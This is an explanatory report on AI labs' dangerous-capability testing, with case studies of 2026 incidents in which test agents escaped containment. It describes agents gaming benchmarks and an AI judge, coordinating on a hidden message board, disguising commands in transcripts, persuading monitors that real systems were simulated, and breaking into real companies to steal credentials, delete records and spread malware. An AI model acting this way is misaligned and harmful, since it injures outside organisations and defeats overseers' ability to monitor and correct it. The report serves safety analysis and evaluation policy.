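# Sharing dangerous-capability tests between AI labs: does it reduce the total risk of testing?

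## Dangerous-capability testing and how it can cause harm

A dangerous-capability evaluation ("dangerous test" for short) tests whether an AI model can do something that could enable severe harm, such as breaking into a computer network or helping a novice make a biological weapon. Frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable models, run these tests before releasing a model, and the results affect what they release. In 2025, several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report*, 2026).

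Testers use three main methods, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026). Automated tests give the model a fixed set of questions or tasks, and software marks the answers. In expert red-teaming, specialists attack or misuse the system to find its dangers. In an uplift study, some people get the model and others get only ordinary tools. Both groups attempt a dangerous task or a safe stand-in for it, and testers compare their results.

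Dangerous-capability testing carries risks of its own. To find out whether a model can hack, testers have to let it hack something, usually with its safeguards reduced. Each large lab does much of this work separately, so the same hazards arise several times. Sharing tests, testers or results could lower the total risk, or it could just concentrate that risk in one place. The outcome depends a good deal on what happens during a test.

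### One cyber test from set-up to score

Most cyber tests are capture-the-flag tasks. The tester hides a "flag", a string of letters and numbers, in a simulated computer system, and the model has to find it by hacking. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, explains in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that the task limits what the model may attack.

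ExploitGym is a public test of this kind. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, ran it on its model GPT-6 Astra and described the procedure in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The test has 869 challenges, each based on a known software flaw: 502 in ordinary programs written in C or C++, 181 in V8 (the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript) and 186 in the core of the Linux operating system. For each challenge, the model gets the source code, a compiled copy of the target, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. Triggering a flaw often only crashes the program, but the model has to turn the flaw into an exploit, which makes the target run the attacker's commands, and then launch that exploit against a separate, restricted machine.

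If the exploit works, the model can read the flag, which the environment generates during the run. A second AI system then checks that the model used the intended flaw rather than a shortcut. The score is the share of challenges solved, with no credit for partial progress, and is plotted against the number of tokens (word fragments) the model wrote. OpenAI used a version of ExploitGym that keeps the environment offline throughout and blocks the installation of new software. These restrictions are part of the test's containment, which keeps the model from reaching anything outside the environment.

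Labs often test a slightly different version of a model from the one they release. They train released models to refuse dangerous requests, and add classifiers, which are filters that monitor a conversation and block prohibited activity. For a test, the lab may switch the classifiers off or supply a "helpful-only" version that it has trained not to refuse. Otherwise the tester would be measuring refusals instead of ability. For example, Astra scored 63.33% on a set of 60 biology questions, well under the expert baseline of 80%. When OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer, the score rose to 90%. The model's real ability lies somewhere between those two scores, so the test doesn't show whether it reaches the expert baseline.

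Removing a model's refusals is only the start of elicitation, the work of bringing out the most a model can do. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives an example from an older model, GPT-4 Turbo, which exploited 5% of one class of software flaw in a benchmark. When another team gave the same model better scaffolding (the software that supplies a model with tools and organises its work), it exploited 71% at the first attempt and 100% with several attempts. A score is therefore a lower bound on what the model can do, and nobody can be sure how much more a better tester would have found.

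Testers use a lot of compute on each model. For *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, UK AISI ran its harder capture-the-flag tasks five times per model, with up to 50 million tokens a run. It also gave Mythos Preview, which Anthropic made, a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network that AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. The model finished the attack in three of ten attempts, using up to 100 million tokens in each, and AISI expected it to do better with more.

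Afterwards someone has to review the transcripts, the records of what the model wrote and did, because a model can capture a flag by cheating. Every model that UK AISI checked attempted to cheat some of the time, such as by searching the internet for solutions or attacking the machine running the test. The test itself can also leak information about the answer. In one of OpenAI's biology tests, the model had to pick out which of five candidate proteins bind to a target, without knowing how many did. Some versions of Astra inferred that exactly one did, because a variable in the test environment had "single_true" in its name.

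Under its Preparedness Framework, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities, OpenAI rates a model "Critical" in cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help. No single benchmark can establish this, and OpenAI's experts also supervised longer trials of Astra. In one trial, Astra built a working attack on a hardened browser in 29 hours, then took another 12 to adapt it to the official release. OpenAI concluded that Astra was Critical. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards, and it limited access to the most advanced cyber abilities.

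### Who runs the tests

The labs do much of the testing themselves, including labs beyond the two or three best known. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2026) describes Amazon's own capture-the-flag tests and expert red teams. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) describes its use of private biology tests alongside public ones.

Labs also bring in outside testers. Irregular, a security company, tested Astra for OpenAI with three sets of tasks. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that on the set with real software and hardware, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and its predecessor solved 34. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, tested Astra's biology capabilities, including those of a helpful-only version. Britain has tested frontier models since November 2023, according to UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends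 Report*, and the US tests them through its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

Many parties test for the same dangers, for different reasons. A lab needs results early, before anyone outside has the model. But it also has a financial interest in releasing the model, and Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in the *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, value third-party testing partly because it can validate developers' claims. Governments want to know about threats to national security whether or not a lab would volunteer the information. If every score is a lower bound, a second team with different tools may also find an ability that the first team missed. Some of the repetition is therefore worthwhile, and removing all of it would make the tests worse.

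### Four ways a test can do harm

The most obvious danger is that the model acts outside its test environment. In a mild case at UK AISI, staff had accidentally misconfigured a cyber test so that it had no solution. The model kept trying, and eventually wrote and ran code on an outside service on the open internet in an attempt to get into AISI's own testing infrastructure. This set off a security alert and did no damage, though AISI concedes that the attempt could have worked against a less secure system. In more serious cases in 2026, models from OpenAI and from Anthropic broke into real computer systems outside the test. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives two reasons to expect this from cyber tests in particular: they favour persistence and creativity in getting round obstacles, and testers run them many thousands of times. At that rate, even a failure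 that occurs once in ten thousand runs will happen fairly soon.

Test materials and answers can also leak. In cyber testing, the first harm from a leak is usually to the test's reliability. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) describes AI agents that worked out how a benchmark generated its flags, which anyone could do from its published code. They could then produce the flag for any task without doing the hacking. A lab that trusted such a score would badly misjudge its model's hacking ability.

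In biology, a model's answer may itself be an information hazard, meaning true information that can cause harm if it spreads. SecureBio's Advanced Screening Evasion test grades, among other things, the quality of a model's strategy for evading screening. Astra's helpful-only version gave the first response SecureBio had seen earn full credit on both of the test's criteria, although expert reviewers were unsure it would work in practice. Such responses should not circulate. Transcripts pose the same problem, and *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) suggests that labs redact them or restrict the riskiest reports to evaluators with strong security. Cyber tests can also create new hazardous information. During one internal test, Astra discovered and exploited two previously unknown software flaws. Until the maintainers fix such flaws, attackers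 could use a record of the run as instructions.

Elicitation carries a different danger, because it can produce a more dangerous model than the tester started with, and someone could steal it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers at OpenAI deliberately made such a model. The company was preparing to publish the weights of gpt-oss (the numbers that make up the trained model, which let anyone who has them run and alter it), and the researchers wanted to know how dangerous a capable attacker could make it. They rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests until it refused almost none, then trained it to solve biology problems using a web browser and to complete capture-the-flag tasks.

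The altered gpt-oss still did worse overall than o3, an OpenAI model that the company had already placed below its "High" danger level, and OpenAI kept the altered weights to itself. A thief would have gained little from those weights, but would gain more from a helpful-only version of Astra. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that preventing theft becomes critical when testers hold versions that attackers lack. Using outside testers creates more ways for attackers to gain access. In April 2026 a small group reportedly used the credentials of a worker at a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models to get into Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted to selected organisations (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model*, 2026). The group gained use of the model, but not its weights.

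Lastly, people can learn dangerous skills during a study. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks that lead up to producing a virus. Four of the 77 with AI help completed the core sequence, as did five of the 76 who had only the internet. That result is fairly reassuring about the AI's effect, but a study like this gives both groups practice. Of the 128 participants who stayed for its full length, 91 succeeded at cell culture (growing living cells). That is an everyday skill in biology, and this route to harm is the most speculative of the four. It would seem less speculative if the tasks were closer to those needed to cause harm, and *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) points to serious ethical constraints on "live-fire" trials.

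### What labs repeat and what they cannot avoid

Much of the work happens before any model runs. Testers have to decide which threat to test for and how to turn it into tasks. In *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025) treat this step as the beginning of good test design. Testers then prepare reference answers, build the test environment and run human studies. For one biology test, OpenAI had scientists with PhDs write out 52 laboratory procedures they had used themselves, with three troubleshooting questions for each, and had 12 other experts take the test to provide a baseline. Hardly any of this work is specific to OpenAI's models. When another lab builds its own equivalent, there is a second set of sensitive answers to guard and a second environment where someone could leave a connection open by mistake.

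The labs already share some dangerous-capability tests. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that automatically marked question sets made up around 40% of Anthropic's biology evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's, and that the three most common sets were publicly described. In cybersecurity, Anthropic and OpenAI both reported results on ExploitGym in September 2026, Anthropic for Claude Mythos 5.1 and OpenAI for Astra.

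Both labs still had to run the test, though, because Astra's score can't stand in for Mythos 5.1's. A new model needs new runs even if the questions stay the same. For uplift studies, labs could reuse the design and perhaps the results of the group without AI, but they would need a new group of people using the new model to measure its effect.

This limits what sharing can achieve. Sharing could reduce the number of separately guarded answer sets, and probably the number of people who take part in human studies, but it can't do much about how often somebody runs a powerful model with reduced safeguards and tells it to attack something. It can, however, make each of those runs safer or more dangerous. If five labs test in one well-built environment, all five benefit, but a hole in that environment could let all five labs' models escape. Engineers would call this a common-cause failure, in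 which several systems fail because they all depend on the same faulty part.

"Pooling" can mean sharing any of four things, each with different risks. Labs can pool materials, such as questions, tasks and reference answers. They can pool environments, so that different models run on the same simulated networks behind the same containment. They can pool testers, as already happens when several labs hire one contractor or give one government institute access. They can also pool results, including scores and warnings about tests that went wrong. A lab would still have to run its own tests after seeing another lab's score, but a warning about a containment flaw in a widely used environment might prevent the next escape. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (2025) similarly argues that government institutes could avoid unnecessary duplication by exchanging early evaluation research,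 with some risk of leaking knowledge about how to make models more capable.

Nearly all of these arrangements face two objections. The antitrust objection is that frontier labs are competitors, so a court or regulator could see an agreement between them about how to test, or about what to do with the results, as an agreement not to compete. The secrecy objection is that sharing can reveal elicitation methods and other sensitive information, and that joint testing can also expose the models and the test infrastructure. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) lists both kinds of exposure among the risks of cooperating on evaluations.

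## OpenAI's internal cyber tests and the Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped the test environment and broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts models and datasets for much of the AI industry. OpenAI ran the test with its own staff, research environment and monitoring, and only the test questions came from outside the company.

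### The test and the models

The questions came from ExploitGym, the benchmark that OpenAI later ran on Astra. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) describes an original set of 898 tasks. University researchers designed it, while co-authors at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on the design and helped with access to their companies' models. The best of those models, Claude Mythos Preview, solved 157 tasks with a two-hour limit for each. Together, the models solved 239 tasks across all runs, including some longer ones.

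Nobody knows how many of the rest can be solved. Turning a software flaw into a working attack is so hard that Wang and colleagues did not have a reference attack for every task, and they warned that some of the flaws might be impossible to exploit. OpenAI checked its records and found 198 tasks that none of its models had ever solved.

OpenAI began a set of ExploitGym runs on July 7 with at least tens of thousands of agents. Each agent was a copy of a model working on one task with tools. Some were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells to the public. Others were copies of a research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents, and never meant to release. Both models ran without OpenAI's usual classifiers. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox (an isolated virtual computer) with no internet access. But the sandboxes all connected to one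 internal service, from which agents could download software packages.

### Two months of warnings

In its technical report of August 26, OpenAI traces the trouble back to May. On May 12, an agent in a training run left a note in the package service asking other agents for a missing file. Other agents found such notes and added their own, using the service as a message board. By May 26, agents had also used it to reach the internet. An internal team noticed both the messages and the internet access around that time.

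On June 27 a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run, and the on-call responders advised that they didn't need to stop it. A week later the agents generated so much traffic that the package service crashed. Responders then found that someone had taken over the service with administrator rights. They rebuilt it, fixed the weaknesses they knew of and allowed cyber tests to resume on July 7. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for that response did not understand the significance of the message board.

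Within a day, agents got back onto the internet by exploiting further flaws in the package service that were unknown to its maker. On July 10, one agent found 14 Hugging Face users' login credentials in a public dataset and posted them for the others. Between July 11 and July 13, agents used these credentials and flaws in Hugging Face's own software to run commands on 41 of its production servers. They took full control of at least one machine, gained administrator-level access to a cluster of others, downloaded four private code repositories and copied a limited amount of private data.

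### Who noticed, and when

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, says its AI-assisted monitoring picked up the attack. The company fixed the vulnerabilities, replaced the stolen credentials and told law enforcement. It found no tampering with the public models and datasets on its site. It knew that an AI agent system had attacked it, but not whose system it was. Its investigators first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but the models' safety filters blocked the requests because the logs they contained were full of real attack commands. The investigators instead ran GLM-5.2, a model with public weights, on their own computers.

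OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. Two days later, an OpenAI security tool flagged agents that were by then attacking OpenAI's own research systems. On July 20, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials after the break-in, and that it had seen the name of an OpenAI server during its own investigation. OpenAI discovered its part in the intrusion a week after the intrusion ended, and went public on July 21.

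Hugging Face published a detailed technical account of the intrusion in late July, and OpenAI revealed the message board on August 5 at Black Hat, a security conference. OpenAI released the technical report on August 26, the same day that an outside investigation it had invited was published. Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI still left out the exact prompt it had given the agents.

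### What the agents were after

OpenAI (2026) first wrote that the models had broken into Hugging Face to obtain the test's solutions. The outside investigation found a different motive. Two researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the message board. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 joined the attack. The research model accounted for roughly 95% of the agents involved.

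Within hours of setting up the board, agents had worked out from public information how to produce the right flag for any task. But they had also read in the benchmark's paper that ExploitGym used an AI judge. They expected the judge to fail them once it saw their transcripts, so they spent days looking for ways to fool it. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to find records of other ExploitGym runs that might show how the scoring worked. OpenAI's version of the test didn't include the judge, so the flags alone would have earned full marks.

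Some agents also tampered with the record of their own actions. In at least 96 transcripts, an agent appeared to run one command while actually running another. The cases the investigators found were small experiments and easy to spot, but the technique is worrying for anyone who reviews transcripts to check whether a test went wrong.

Wijk and colleagues describe several limits of their investigation. OpenAI chose the dates they could examine and could redact non-public information. The investigation did not cover the quality of OpenAI's safeguards or planned fixes, so it provides no evidence about whether those fixes work. The transcripts were also too long for three people to read, so GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, did much of the analysis. The investigators saw no sign that it lied to them, but they aren't confident that they would have noticed. Their findings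 are still good evidence about the agents' motives.

### OpenAI's explanation and remedies

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident to four kinds of bad behaviour by the models: cheating to get a better score, persisting with tasks that looked impossible, communicating without permission and adopting other agents' goals. Training had encouraged some of this behaviour. In one training task, an agent was rewarded for breaking into the testing system and copying the reference answer. The tasks that looked impossible seem to have mattered a great deal. The 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had solved made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Agents that were allowed to do more reasoning were more likely to join in.

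OpenAI also found that the safeguards on its public products would have detected the activity. Some of these safeguards would be more useful in a test than others. The classifiers would have flagged the test itself as well as the hacking. When Wang and colleagues turned OpenAI's default filters back on for an earlier model, GPT-5.5, the filters stopped 88.2% of attempts before the model used any tools, and none of the remaining attempts made any progress.

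The other safeguards look more useful because they can still allow hacking inside the sandbox. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, the instructions and software that surround its public models cut the models' tendency to attack outside infrastructure more than a hundredfold. A second AI system that reviews risky actions would have flagged most of the dangerous ones in the runs OpenAI checked. OpenAI believes its current monitoring of models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. Before the incident, OpenAI used such monitoring on much of its other work, but not on these tests.

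These results come from hindsight, since OpenAI already knew the details of the incident. An alert also helps only if somebody acts on it, and staff had seen signs of trouble in May, June and early July but had not stopped the tests for long.

Some of the changes OpenAI announced address that. It now requires monitoring of written reasoning in every test and reinforcement-learning run where a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. The most serious alerts page staff at any hour. OpenAI expects staff to pause the work if they can't show within 30 minutes that an alert is false. High-risk tests must run in stronger sandboxes, behind two independent layers of network controls, with no direct or indirect route to the internet. OpenAI is also training models to stop and report a broken task. It shut down the research model and locked away the model's weights. OpenAI's largest planned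 reinforcement-learning run was still on hold in late August.

### What pooling would have changed

A shared test environment might have contained the agents. OpenAI's research environment was used for ordinary training as well as hacking tests, and it included the package service because much of that work needed it. If labs built a shared environment only for dangerous tests, they could leave such a service out. That seems feasible, since OpenAI later ran ExploitGym on Astra offline. The labs could also split the cost of attacking the containment themselves before testing any model in it.

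However, OpenAI is a large company that can afford good security. It had tested this sandbox, and agents still got out through flaws the software's maker didn't know about. A jointly owned environment would have unknown flaws too. According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), researchers warn that better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents improve. Moving the tests to an outside organisation's computers wouldn't solve the problem either, because OpenAI has separately disclosed unsanctioned actions by its models in tests that outside organisations ran.

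The incident also shows, on a small scale, how a shared environment could go wrong. Thousands of supposedly separate agents used one package service, and through it they found each other, divided up the work and passed on stolen credentials. If five labs' models had been using that service, all five could have joined in. Labs could avoid this by sharing the design of an environment and giving each test its own sealed copy. A flaw in the design would then exist in every copy, but agents in one copy couldn't tell agents in the others about it.

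Having many copies of a test also adds risk. One of ExploitGym's creators explained in The Star's *Creator of test that OpenAI models tried to cheat sounds alarm* (2026) that many instances of CyberGym, an older benchmark from some of the same researchers, exist so that developers can test with it. One instance was running in a customer's account on Modal, a cloud computing service. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents reached this instance during the incident. It required no login, and the agents took it over and used it as a base for attacking Hugging Face. Fewer, better-secured copies would have given the agents fewer opportunities to do this.

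The case for exchanging warnings is stronger, though not conclusive. OpenAI restarted the tests despite three warnings of its own, so one more from a competitor might not have stopped it either. But each warning reached people who saw only part of the problem. Wijk and colleagues mention that other companies' agents have also set up improvised message boards. If the labs had been comparing such cases in June, somebody might have recognised the pattern. If OpenAI had been required to report near-misses, someone there would also have had to write down what had happened in May and why it mattered. The July disclosure did prompt Anthropic to review its own test transcripts, where it found break-ins by its own models. Exchanging warnings also adds little new danger, provided that the labs leave out the details of unfixed flaws.

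One could also read the incident as a warning against pooling tests, because ExploitGym was already shared. Its published code and paper gave the agents a way to generate the flags and a reason to think the flags weren't enough. They went to Hugging Face because they expected to find material there from other people's runs. A secret test written inside OpenAI would have given them none of these clues.

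This reading explains the agents' route better than it explains why they broke out. In May, OpenAI's agents were already bypassing their restrictions when files were missing from ordinary training tasks unrelated to ExploitGym. One agent searched Hugging Face for a missing file, using a login credential that a user had left exposed. Most of the trouble with ExploitGym also came from its being public, and labs could share a test among themselves without publishing its code. They would still share the test's mistakes, including any unsolvable tasks, but they could share corrections too. OpenAI's list of 198 unsolved tasks would be useful to every other lab that runs the benchmark.

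## One testing contractor and failures at four labs

OpenAI ran the tests behind the Hugging Face intrusion on its own systems. Soon after it disclosed that intrusion, a second group of break-ins became public, involving four competing labs that had used the same outside tester. Irregular, the security company that tested Astra, also ran hacking tests on models from Anthropic, Meta and Google. Its test environment gave the models a live internet connection they should not have had. In a small number of runs, models from all four labs used it to enter real organisations' computer systems.

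### How the tests went wrong

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* reports that the company usually has 48 to 72 hours to test a model before release. In that time it runs thousands of simulations on the new model and at least one other for comparison. The trouble arose in one of its most advanced sets of tests, which measures whether a model can carry out a multi-stage hacking campaign.

In one scenario, the model helps a malicious employee of a medium-sized company access sensitive data in the company's database. Irregular's engineers invented a company name that they believed no real organisation used, but they had missed a little-known website with a matching address. The instructions gave the model the fictional company's name and internal addresses. The model attacked the simulated company as intended in nearly every run, but in a handful of runs it attacked the real website.

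Anthropic had told its models that they had no internet access, and OpenAI's models had been told the same. Both labs' models ran without the usual filters against hacking.

The labs' disclosures came out one at a time over seven weeks. Anthropic described its first three incidents in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and a fourth in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). OpenAI published a short account of its case. The fullest account of Meta's case is a Reuters report, reprinted in Claims Journal as *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (2026). Two news reports cover Google's case: Sabin's *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (2026) and Kerns's *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (2026).

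| Lab | Model | Date of event | Date of disclosure | Known harm | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | January 2026 | September 9 | Broke into outside systems; few details published | Anthropic |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | April 2026 or later | July 30 | Entered one company's systems, took credentials, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records | Anthropic |
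| Anthropic | Claude Mythos 5 | April 2026 or later | July 30 | Published malicious software that ran on 15 outside systems; entered a security company's live database | Anthropic |
| Anthropic | Unreleased research model | April 2026 or later | July 30 | Entered one company's systems | Anthropic |
| OpenAI | Not named | Not given | August 4 | Entered one website and used its credentials; no known effect beyond the site's own data | OpenAI |
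| Meta | Muse Spark 1.1, according to press reports | Not given | August 5 | Entered one company's systems and reportedly altered them | Claims Journal |
| Google | A Gemini model | May 2026 | September 18 | Entered three companies' systems; reportedly took no information | Sabin; Kerns |

The rows may overlap, because models from different labs seem to have attacked the same website. The known harm is fairly small, partly because of luck. Mythos 5 put its malicious software on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python programs are installed, so anyone could have downloaded it. PyPI's security systems removed it within about an hour. Anthropic believes all 15 systems that ran it belonged to security companies, which install new software on isolated machines to check it for dangers. One of them still leaked credentials that let the model into its database.

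### Anthropic's search of its records

Anthropic began searching the records of its cyber tests on July 23, two days after OpenAI's announcement. It found runs in which Claude might have reached the internet and stopped all its cyber tests the same day. The search covered 141,006 runs in which Claude could have had internet access. By the next day, Anthropic had identified three incidents in six runs, or about one run in 23,500. It notified Irregular and the affected organisations on July 27. It could reach only two of the three organisations at first, and neither had noticed anything.

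That search missed an incident. Anthropic had relied on AI agents to pick out the relevant transcripts, and the agents had overlooked a set of runs that also had internet access. Staff found the set in August while gathering transcripts to share with METR, the non-profit evaluator that had helped investigate the Hugging Face intrusion. The set included the January break-in by an early version of Opus 4.6, which brought the total to four incidents in seven runs.

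Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests unrelated to hacking. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

This second search is much more reassuring than the first, although it relied on Claude to judge other Claude models' behaviour. Anthropic found that this can go wrong. When it tried out new monitors that read a model's written reasoning after a run, they missed the Mythos 5 incident because they accepted Mythos 5's persistent arguments that its surroundings were simulated. The wider search did find that incident, so it at least avoided this error.

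The length of these runs helps explain the original failure to notice. In each of the seven, the model actively worked for between 10 and 34 hours, and Mythos 5 took almost 1,900 actions in its run. Anthropic monitored some high-risk tests as they ran but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. Sampling would probably miss something that happened in so few runs.

### From operational failure to biased reasoning

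In July, Anthropic mostly blamed the set-up of the tests. It called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, meaning that a model does not behave as its developers intend. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access and were in a simulation, so the models had some reason to treat whatever they found as part of the exercise. Anthropic also drew some hope from the unreleased research model, the newest of the three, which stopped its attack when it identified the target as real.

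By September, Anthropic had changed its mind. It said it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs, and identified two alignment problems. One was biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on. The other was recklessness, a willingness to cause harm to finish a narrow task.

The evidence is strongest for Mythos 5. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each piece of output that the original had seen during its run, without the surrounding context. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to come from real systems. During the run itself, the model had clearly identified only about 1% of them that way in its written reasoning. Mythos 5 could evidently recognise the real internet, but rarely did so while it had a task to finish.

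Anthropic also replayed parts of the run with altered evidence. At the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to publishing its malicious software, it said the target might be real in about 11% of replays, and in 88% when there were stronger signs of a real network. It went ahead about 45% of the time in either case. An explicit statement that the machine was on the public internet stopped it from publishing the software by its original route, but in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

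Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognised that its target was a real company, but wrongly assumed it had permission to attack because the company shared the fictional target's name and was reachable from the test. It went ahead much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. The research model did test whether the internet was real, but concluded that it was inside a complete replica. It later realised its mistake and stopped, but in most replays it kept attacking. The replays undercut the hope Anthropic had taken in July from the model's decision to stop.

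Newer models do better, though still not well. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 test, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models took such actions only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so the result is weak evidence of what they would do on the real internet.

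These experiments have weaknesses. Anthropic was studying its own models, it relied heavily on other AI models to classify the results, and each replay starts from a run in which the model has already started to go wrong. Anthropic has also examined the January incident only briefly. But the main finding is easier to believe because it was unflattering to Anthropic and corrected the company's earlier account.

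After the September assessment, Anthropic still believes that none of the four incidents would have happened if the test environment had been cut off from the internet as intended. The open connection made the break-ins possible, and the models' behaviour then determined how far they went.

Anthropic signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation of all four incidents. The investigation, which may still be under way, was set to run for eight weeks, and the two sides can extend it. METR can see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's staff are allowed to share confidential information with it. METR does not appear to have published any findings by early December 2026.

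METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published separate work on Anthropic in October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal risk report, and Anthropic could veto publication. Their review can't replace an investigation of the incidents. For now, the best independent evidence is the Mythos 5 transcript, which Anthropic released for others to study.

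### Irregular's defence and its critics

Irregular says all the labs' disclosures concern one underlying issue, which came from a single scenario and which it fixed before Anthropic's announcement. It says the failures occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. According to Irregular, its monitoring missed them because almost everything a model does in a hacking test looks like an attack. Ordinary security tools therefore raise alarms about behaviour that the test is meant to produce, and an attack on the wrong target is hard to pick out among thousands of legitimate ones.

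Irregular also defends giving models some internet access. Real attackers use the internet, so a model tested without it may look less dangerous than it would be in their hands. This is a fair point about the quality of the tests, but it doesn't excuse what happened here, because the labs thought the models had no internet access. A tester who wants internet access for realism can decide on it openly and plan for the risks.

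Matthew Mittelsteadt, a security expert at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, criticized the lapse in Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026), saying that keeping models offline was a matter of "basic control measures". Matt Fredrikson, who runs Gray Swan, another company that tests AI models, was more sympathetic and suggested that testers may need new best practices. Mittelsteadt has the better argument on this failure, because the models did not have to get past any containment and someone could have found the open connection by checking for it before the tests began.

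Irregular also drew criticism for saying little. On August 7, Martin (2026) reported in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* that the company had declined to say whether the problem affected any clients beyond Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Google's case became public six weeks later. Irregular has since said that it notified all the relevant labs in late July, so it had already told Google when it declined to answer. It says it waited for its customers to make their statements before giving its own account, out of respect for their processes.

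Irregular argued that the incident reveals nothing notable about any specific model's capabilities or behaviour, because the website was so poorly protected that most frontier models could have broken in. That may be true of capabilities, but Anthropic's replays later showed large differences in how its models responded to signs that a target was real or off limits.

Irregular has disabled the affected test, expanded its manual review of what models do and set up an internal team to challenge its assumptions about containment. According to Semafor, the company also cut off internet access for all the models it tests until it has a new way to contain them. It plans a white paper on running cyber tests safely, and OpenAI has said it will contribute.

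### One fault or several

Irregular's claim of a single scenario is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's report that each of its first three incidents involved a different fictional scenario. The matching name explains the Opus 4.7 break-in but not the other two incidents. Mythos 5 had no information that the security company existed when it published its malicious software. The research model scanned about 9,000 possible targets after it failed to reach the simulated one, and attacked a company unrelated to the exercise.

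All of the cases involved an open internet connection. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta each reported it in their own cases, and Irregular confirmed to Sabin that the same security issues were behind Google's. The name clash was a second fault, which led several labs' models to the same website. OpenAI's and Google's cases both involved a fictional target that shared its name with a real one, and Irregular acknowledges that different models attacked the same site. The best reading is therefore that the open connection made every break-in possible, and that the name clash in one scenario made some of them more likely.

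Anthropic's earliest incident happened in January and others date from April, which doesn't fit the claim in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) that all the incidents happened in May, in the same tests. The connection must have been open in at least some tests over several months, so a single slip in one batch of tests is an unlikely explanation.

A source familiar with the matter gave Sabin a more plausible explanation: the labs and Irregular had different expectations and had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards for tests that typically did have internet access. Anthropic also attributes the problem to a misunderstanding with Irregular. If so, the "misconfiguration" was partly miscommunication, which Irregular may have repeated with several customers.

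The labs also made mistakes. Anthropic concedes that it relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment, and that either it or the contractor could have checked the connection beforehand or watched the runs more closely. The other three labs have published much less about their part. But all four sent models into an environment with an open connection, and apparently none of them found it until Anthropic did in July. So besides the one fault at the contractor, there was probably a similar gap in checking at each lab.

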